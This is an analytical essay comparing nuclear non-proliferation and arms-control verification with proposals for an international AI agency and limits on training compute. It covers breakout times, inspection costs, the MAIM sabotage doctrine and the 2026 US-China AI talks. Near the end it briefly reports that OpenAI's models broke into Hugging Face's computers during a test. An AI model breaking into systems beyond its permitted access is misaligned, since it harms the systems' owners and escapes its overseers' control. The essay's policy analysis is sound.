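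Supplier states support the inspections by controlling exports. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points to Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates the rules for equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses.

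The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to limit their own arsenals. They counted missiles, bombers and, in later treaties, the warheads ready for launch. For the first agreements, in 1972, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. From 1987, inspectors also visited missile bases, where they mostly counted and measured.

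| Part | States bound | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Acquiring nuclear weapons | IAEA |
| IAEA safeguards | Mainly the same states | Diverting nuclear material to weapons | IAEA |
| Supplier controls | Exporting states | Sales to states without safeguards | Each exporting government |
| US-Russian treaties | The United States and Russia | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Each side checks the other |

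Only the supplier controls have a counterpart in AI. Belfield calls the American restrictions on chips the beginning of a non-proliferation regime, but no treaty rewards buyers for accepting limits, no international body inspects data centres, and nothing caps what the leading AI powers build for themselves.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, a little for most reactor fuel and much more for a bomb. The IAEA bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material a state would need for one weapon. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures are higher for less concentrated material, at 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

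Each state reports how much material it has and where, and each plant's operator keeps accounts of it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, receives 120 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 270 kg left. If inspectors find only 244 kg, 26 kg is missing, which is more than a significant quantity.

A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could lose a significant quantity within a measurement error of 0.1%, so the IAEA also seals containers, installs cameras and checks that buildings match their declared plans. Inspectors measure many containers roughly to catch someone who has emptied a few, and analyse a random sample precisely to catch someone who has taken a little from many. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

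The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Critics quoted by Baker think these intervals are too long for modern enrichment plants. They also think a bomb could take between a half and an eighth of the material the agency officially assumes is needed. The agency carries out about 2,900 inspections a year and had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022.

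### Enriched uranium and AI chips, point by point

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence in the other two.

| Point | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of production | Needs an enrichment plant, which several states have built in secret or openly | Needs the world's most advanced factories | Chips |
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item the suppliers' group controls | 1 to 3 companies at many steps | Chips |
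| Detectability | Gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves traces | No radiation, but large sites use a lot of power | Uranium |
| Civilian use | Most reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it could make a bomb | The same chip can serve customers or train a dangerous model | Uranium |
| Quantity in circulation | Held mostly at a limited number of known facilities | About 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Uranium |
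| Useful life | Many thousands of years | A few years at the frontier | Chips |
| Amount needed | Has a lower limit set by physics | Falls as algorithms improve | Uranium |
| Copying the product | Every warhead needs its own material | Model weights cost almost nothing to copy | Uranium |

The supplier counts come from Belfield, who concludes that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in this respect. The main exception is chip design, which has become less concentrated.

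Nuclear material is easier to detect than chips. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles that the owner cannot explain, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Radiation detectors at borders cannot detect chips. Civilian use of chips is also harder to separate from dangerous use. A state that makes a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel has to enrich the fuel further, which gives inspectors something to look for, but a data centre can switch from answering customers to training a forbidden model without changing any hardware.

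Belfield argues that the short life of chips gives suppliers lasting power over their customers, because nobody can stockpile chips for long and stay competitive. This argument is good for the frontier but weaker for a fixed dangerous capability, since an old H100 that still works performs as many operations as ever and better algorithms get more out of each one. A cluster that has finished training one model can also start on the next, so chips resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium more than the uranium itself, which is tied up once it is in a bomb.

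### Why falling requirements and copying matter most

A nuclear bomb needs enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. Better design lowers that amount, as the IAEA's critics point out, but cannot bring it close to zero. The agency can therefore keep the same thresholds, which it calls "significant quantities", for decades.

Nobody has set a significant quantity for chips, but the previous figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and inspectors want to find any group of chips that could train it within six months. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, this would take about 16,000 H100s. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the significant quantity falls to 2,000 H100s after two years and 250 after four.

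| | End of 2025 | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| World stock, growing fourfold a year | 20 million | 320 million |
| Share of the stock needed | 0.08% | 0.0006% |
| Random inspections for a 90% chance of finding one | 2,900 | 370,000 |

The inspectors' task becomes about 128 times larger in two years, with a factor of eight from better algorithms and a further factor of sixteen from new chips. They would also have to keep revising the quantity, using efficiency figures that developers treat as trade secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the effect of compute on an AI system's abilities to the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. The comparison is reasonable for models of the same age and design, but it becomes inaccurate over several years.

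Copying makes each failure of compute controls more serious. A state that evades the IAEA and builds one bomb needs more material for a second, whereas a developer who evades a compute limit and publishes the weights gives the model to everyone with a suitable server. Bomb designs can also be copied, but they are little use without uranium or plutonium, while a trained model is already the finished product. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Sastry and colleagues recognise that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel, and therefore borrow the general logic of controlling inputs rather than the nuclear rules themselves. Ansari mentions that the weights of the largest models run to terabytes, so a company may notice someone copying them.

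Counting nuclear material therefore also limits the number of bombs, while counting chips does not limit the number of copies of a model.

### Baker's case for verification

Baker, who later led the 2025 study of six layers of verification, examined three groups of nuclear agreements: the non-proliferation treaties that the IAEA verifies, the US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on weapons, and the bans on nuclear tests. Baker compared how each group was verified, what negotiators objected to, and which violations inspectors missed.

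The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The network of about 300 sensor stations built to detect nuclear explosions picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. Weaker, earlier systems did worse, and inspections under the IAEA's original agreements repeatedly missed secret facilities that they had not been designed to find.

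This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states have tested the strongest inspection systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, which date from the 1990s. Baker also accepts that the public would not know about a violation that a state had successfully kept secret.

For AI, the study covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into them. For each of the main objections that negotiators raised in the nuclear talks, it examines whether states eventually accepted something at least as difficult.

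The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, despite objections about secrecy. Under New START, the 2010 treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. If engineers can build something similar for chips, so that inspectors can check whether a rule was followed without seeing the model or its data, AI companies would reveal no more than the two armed forces did.

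The cost of inspections was another concern. In a deliberately pessimistic calculation, Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, where a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the violation. By a similarly rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year. But the calculation keeps the number of chips needed for a violation fixed, so it does not show that costs would stay acceptable if better algorithms let violators use fewer chips.

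Negotiators also lacked precedents at first and built them gradually. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities, and only in the 1990s gained wide powers to look for undeclared ones. Some governments had once considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

Baker concludes from this history that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, if two preparations come first. Engineers have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but each state had to ratify others, which took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

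Neither preparation is complete, and Ansari rates the chip-based checks that a treaty would need most as still at the research stage. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot projects, citing the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union showed that seismic instruments could monitor nuclear tests. A similar trial at one American and one Chinese data centre would provide better evidence than any historical comparison.

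### What the sceptics dispute

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these stress the idea's limits. Their main objections are that software is hard to monitor, that AI changes faster than institutions can, that private companies play a leading role, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Some add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

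The objection about software is weaker against Baker's proposal, which relies on inspecting hardware, but it applies again once a developer releases a model. The role of private companies has some precedent, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear power stations.

Delay is a much more serious problem. The IAEA did not agree on its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 30,000-fold in ten years, and the first rules of an AI agency that took as long to get started would be useless.

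Disagreement about the danger may prevent any agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from spreading. The earlier Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues expect a broad AI agreement to remain unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding about AI.

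Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits are real, but they do not show that a copy of the IAEA would work. Baker's more specific argument about inspections supports that claim better.

### An agency and a treaty for AI

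In a paper dated 2024 but published in 2025, Belfield proposes AI versions of both the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, check that companies and states followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It would start by checking published documents and monitoring remotely, and might later visit data centres.

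Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy chips again. The first step would be a register of chips, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

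Countries without leading AI companies would accept oversight in return for access to chips, help with skills and computing infrastructure, and a part in AI projects that serve public purposes. The arrangement follows the IAEA's dual role of promoting nuclear energy and preventing its military use. On paper it is more generous than the nuclear bargain, because a compliant country could buy the chips to train a frontier model, while states without nuclear weapons must agree not to acquire them.

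The same paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could combine frontier training in one joint project, which would make the offer less equal. Countries outside the project would accept inspections without any say over the most powerful models, a position close to that of states without nuclear weapons. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the chip agreement as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

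Nuclear history suggests one way to reduce such resentment. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States could do the equivalent by letting the agency inspect the data centres that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use.

Access to advanced chips may also lose value as a reward. A country refused the chips can still download an open-weight model, which may be enough for many governments. Nuclear suppliers never faced a comparable free alternative to the reactors they sold.

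China is a bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of spying. The Soviet Union, by contrast, belonged to both the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. An agency without China would mostly inspect countries that already cooperate with Washington. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips by proving that it met the standards. Since Belfield wrote, the United States has approved a path for selling China H200s without requiring safety tests of the models trained on them, so China has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips.

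The plan assumes frontier training runs will keep getting larger. Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, about 400 times the largest in Epoch AI's records. Runs of that size would let the agency concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield says the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests algorithms are improving this much. An agency might therefore have to monitor all the compute the leading companies use, not only their largest training runs.

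## Why nuclear agreements have failed, and what could break a compute agreement

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would copy a system that has failed several times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb, and the United States withdrew from a deal that Iran was complying with. Two treaties that limited American and Russian weapons also ended after years of working well. An agreement on compute could fail in any of these ways, and the other parties might have much less time to respond.

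### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq secretly began working to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. They found the declared material where Iraq said it was and reported nothing wrong.

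After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered much wider inspections in Iraq. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the earlier inspections, and Baker credits the shock of this with persuading governments to strengthen inspections. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which requires participating states to describe far more of their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now apply it.

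A compute agreement that covered only registered data centres would have the same weakness. A state could put 9,600 smuggled or home-made chips in an ordinary industrial building, where they would draw about 12 megawatts before cooling. Governments took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol, which would be far too long for compute if algorithms keep improving at their historical rate. The first version of a compute agreement should therefore probably include the right to visit undeclared sites.

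### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

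North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

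Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, so this was mainly a failure of enforcement. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

A state that left a compute agreement would likewise keep the chips it had bought as a member. With 32,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP during a three-month notice period. Suppliers could reduce this risk by renting out remote access to chips instead of selling them, or by selling chips that stop working when a licence expires, if engineers can make such chips secure.

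### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

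President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, arguing that it was too weak and too short, and reimposed sanctions. Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this uranium, according to the IAEA. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity" for one weapon.

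On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

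The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections have barely resumed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before November. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In early December, its nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

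The deal collapsed because one party withdrew the reward, even though the inspections were working. Proposals to supply chips in return for oversight have the same weakness. A country that accepted inspectors in its data centres could lose its chip supply after the next American election, so it would have reason to build up its own.

The bombing also made Iran's uranium harder to track. Before June 2025, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. The strikes badly damaged three enrichment plants, but the United States and its European allies now complain that the agency has "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile. An attack on a registered data centre could have a similar result if the owner moved the surviving chips and stopped reporting them.

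### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty allowed inspections for another ten years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, later said the missile's range was just under 500 km, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

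Baker counts the development of a banned missile among the violations that verification detected. American intelligence agencies discovered the violation years after inspections had ended, and they could not publish all their evidence. The treaty's commission for disputes had no power to settle them, so the two governments argued for five years.

Disputes about compute could be even harder to settle. Suppose American spies report that a Chinese cluster is training a forbidden model, and China replies that it is using the chips to answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning looks much like ordinary use from outside, and the United States would not want to reveal its source. An agreement could require the accused state to submit its training records for testing within days. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation. Other governments could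 then see whether a state had broken the rules without relying on spies.

### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, because it allowed only one extension and the two countries had already used it.

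According to a Russian state outlet, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Kommersant reported that the United States instead wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). When the treaty ended, the two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In late September, negotiations on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

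The three largest nuclear powers announced on 19 November that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). As of December 2026, no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals.

New START's inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, neither of which had anything to do with the treaty. A dispute over Taiwan is the most likely cause of a similar breakdown in a compute agreement between the United States and China. After one meeting in November 2023, China refused to continue nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there could end inspections and cut off the chip supply at the same time.

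### What the agreements achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

Treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit. American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and the end of the Cold War made the largest reductions possible. But even the IAEA's weaker early inspections seem to have helped. Baker finds that every state that hid facilities from inspectors was discovered, or gave up its programme, before it had a weapon.

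An imperfect system could achieve this because building a bomb stayed slow and expensive. A state that gave up on a bomb in 1980 would still have needed years of visible work if it started again in 1990. But a state that gave up on a dangerous AI model could probably train one far more easily ten years later.

### How quickly a violator could train a model

Breakout time is the time a party would need to go from visible compliance to the forbidden result. For a training run, the simplest estimate is:

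breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip)

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, the rate Meta achieved with Llama, one H100 performs about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 96,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 about 9,600 and a run of 10^24 about 960.

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, so breakout time shortens even if the violator adds no chips. The table covers a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when an agreement begins, assuming the requirement halves every eight months.

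| Time since agreement | FLOP needed | With 96,000 H100s | With 9,600 | With 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 30 days | 300 days | 8 years |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11 days | 106 days | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 days | 38 days | 1 year |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 days | 13 days | 133 days |

A hidden cluster of 9,600 chips is only a moderate danger at first, because inspectors and spies have 300 days to find it before it finishes a training run, but two years later they have only 38 days. The IAEA's board normally meets once a quarter, so the whole run could easily take place between two meetings of a similar body.

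Iran's breakout time also shrank, from about a year to a few weeks or less, but only after it installed better centrifuges and stockpiled enriched uranium. Inspectors could see both while they had access. But a discovery could halve the compute needed for training without changing anything an inspector could count.

A lawful model can also give a violator a head start, just as partly enriched uranium does. If an agreement capped training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a state could train a model up to the cap and then continue in secret. With 96,000 H100s, the state would reach 10^26 FLOP in another 15 days.

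These breakout times are too short in one respect, because they cover only the final training run. The violator would also need researchers, data and experiments to learn the better methods, and any of these could expose the violation. A ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would slow the decline in breakout times shown in the table if states could enforce it. But a violator that already had the methods, or could copy them from published work, would need little more than the chips.

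### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

If inspectors find a violation, governments still have to respond. The UN has sanctioned North Korea since 2006, and the country has tested five more nuclear bombs under those sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored them. The United States and China also have vetoes, so the Security Council could not punish either of them for breaking a compute agreement.

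Cutting off the chip supply would hurt a country that imports its chips, but slowly. If the world's stock grows fourfold a year, a country that has 10% of it and gets no more will have 2.5% a year later. This is a strong deterrent for a government that wants a competitive AI industry for many years, but it would not stop a run already under way on chips the violator owns.

The threat of a cut-off is also weak against the two most important parties. The United States designs most of the chips and would be the one imposing the cut-off, while China has been under export controls since 2022 and is expanding its own production. The United States would first have to restore some of China's supply for China to have something to lose.

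### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a faster and more dangerous form of enforcement. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would terrify its rivals, who would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by spying and secretly interfering with training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hatz explains that it adapts mutual assured destruction, the theory that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

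Critics doubt that the comparison holds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that states cannot see enough of their rivals' progress, that nobody has defined what would justify an attack, and that sabotage might not work. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that threats of sabotage could lead to escalation. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, before its rival finishes training, whereas in a nuclear standoff it can wait until it has been attacked because its submarines will survive to retaliate.

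The breakout table suggests that a government might have only 38 days to notice a hidden run, become confident enough to risk a war and carry out the attack, which looks very difficult. If it acted too late, the rival could already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Iran's experience also suggests that bombing can destroy the facilities and still leave the attacker unsure what has survived. The United States and Israel were attacking a country without nuclear weapons, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

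Hatz also describes work by Baum and colleagues on the opposite use of deterrence, in which states threaten to retaliate for attacks on their essential AI infrastructure. If the United States and China both made that threat credible, MAIM would either stop deterring anyone or become much more likely to end in war.

Supporters of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence has never had perfectly clear red lines either, and that even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth billions of dollars might discourage a government. That is plausible for large, visible sites. But MAIM is more persuasive as a reason to accept inspections than as a replacement for them, because a state that fears sabotage benefits if it can prove that it is not training a forbidden model.

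### The US-China talks of 2026

An agreement on compute would need at least the United States and China. Their governments held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) considers this agreement the most significant result of those talks. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) points out that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue.

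Contacts resumed in 2026. The table separates what the governments have put in writing from what officials have only said.

| Date | What the parties agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May | To hold a dialogue between governments on AI | Published Chinese statement |
| 25–26 September | To set up the dialogue, with another exchange by November | Separate American and Chinese texts |
| 25–26 September | To set up a communication channel for AI incidents | Separate American and Chinese texts |
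| 19 November | To hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, together with Russia | Joint declaration |
| 19 November | That guardrails for AI are good | Spoken remark by Trump |
| 20 November | That humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The September texts are the strongest evidence of cooperation on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely, except that the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither passage mentions inspections, chips or limits on training. Xi had urged safeguards at the White House that week while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

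The November commitments on AI are much weaker. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, because it covers all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But his account comes from a television interview, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even the written declaration on nuclear risks sets no timetable. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

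China's position on nuclear weapons suggests what it might demand on compute. It has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), and it has refused to negotiate limits until the other two make deep cuts. Trump said in November that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, so China could object for the same reason to any agreement that froze each country's stock of chips. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would be easier for China to accept, because it would restrict the leading American companies at least as much as their Chinese rivals. Xi's November statement left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia cut first, which may mean that China has become more flexible.

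The two governments also lack the staff and institutions to turn a summit promise into rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process".

Such a channel can still be useful. If an American model broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face's, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed on the first limits on their arsenals nine years later. Better algorithms would leave governments much less time than that to agree on compute limits.
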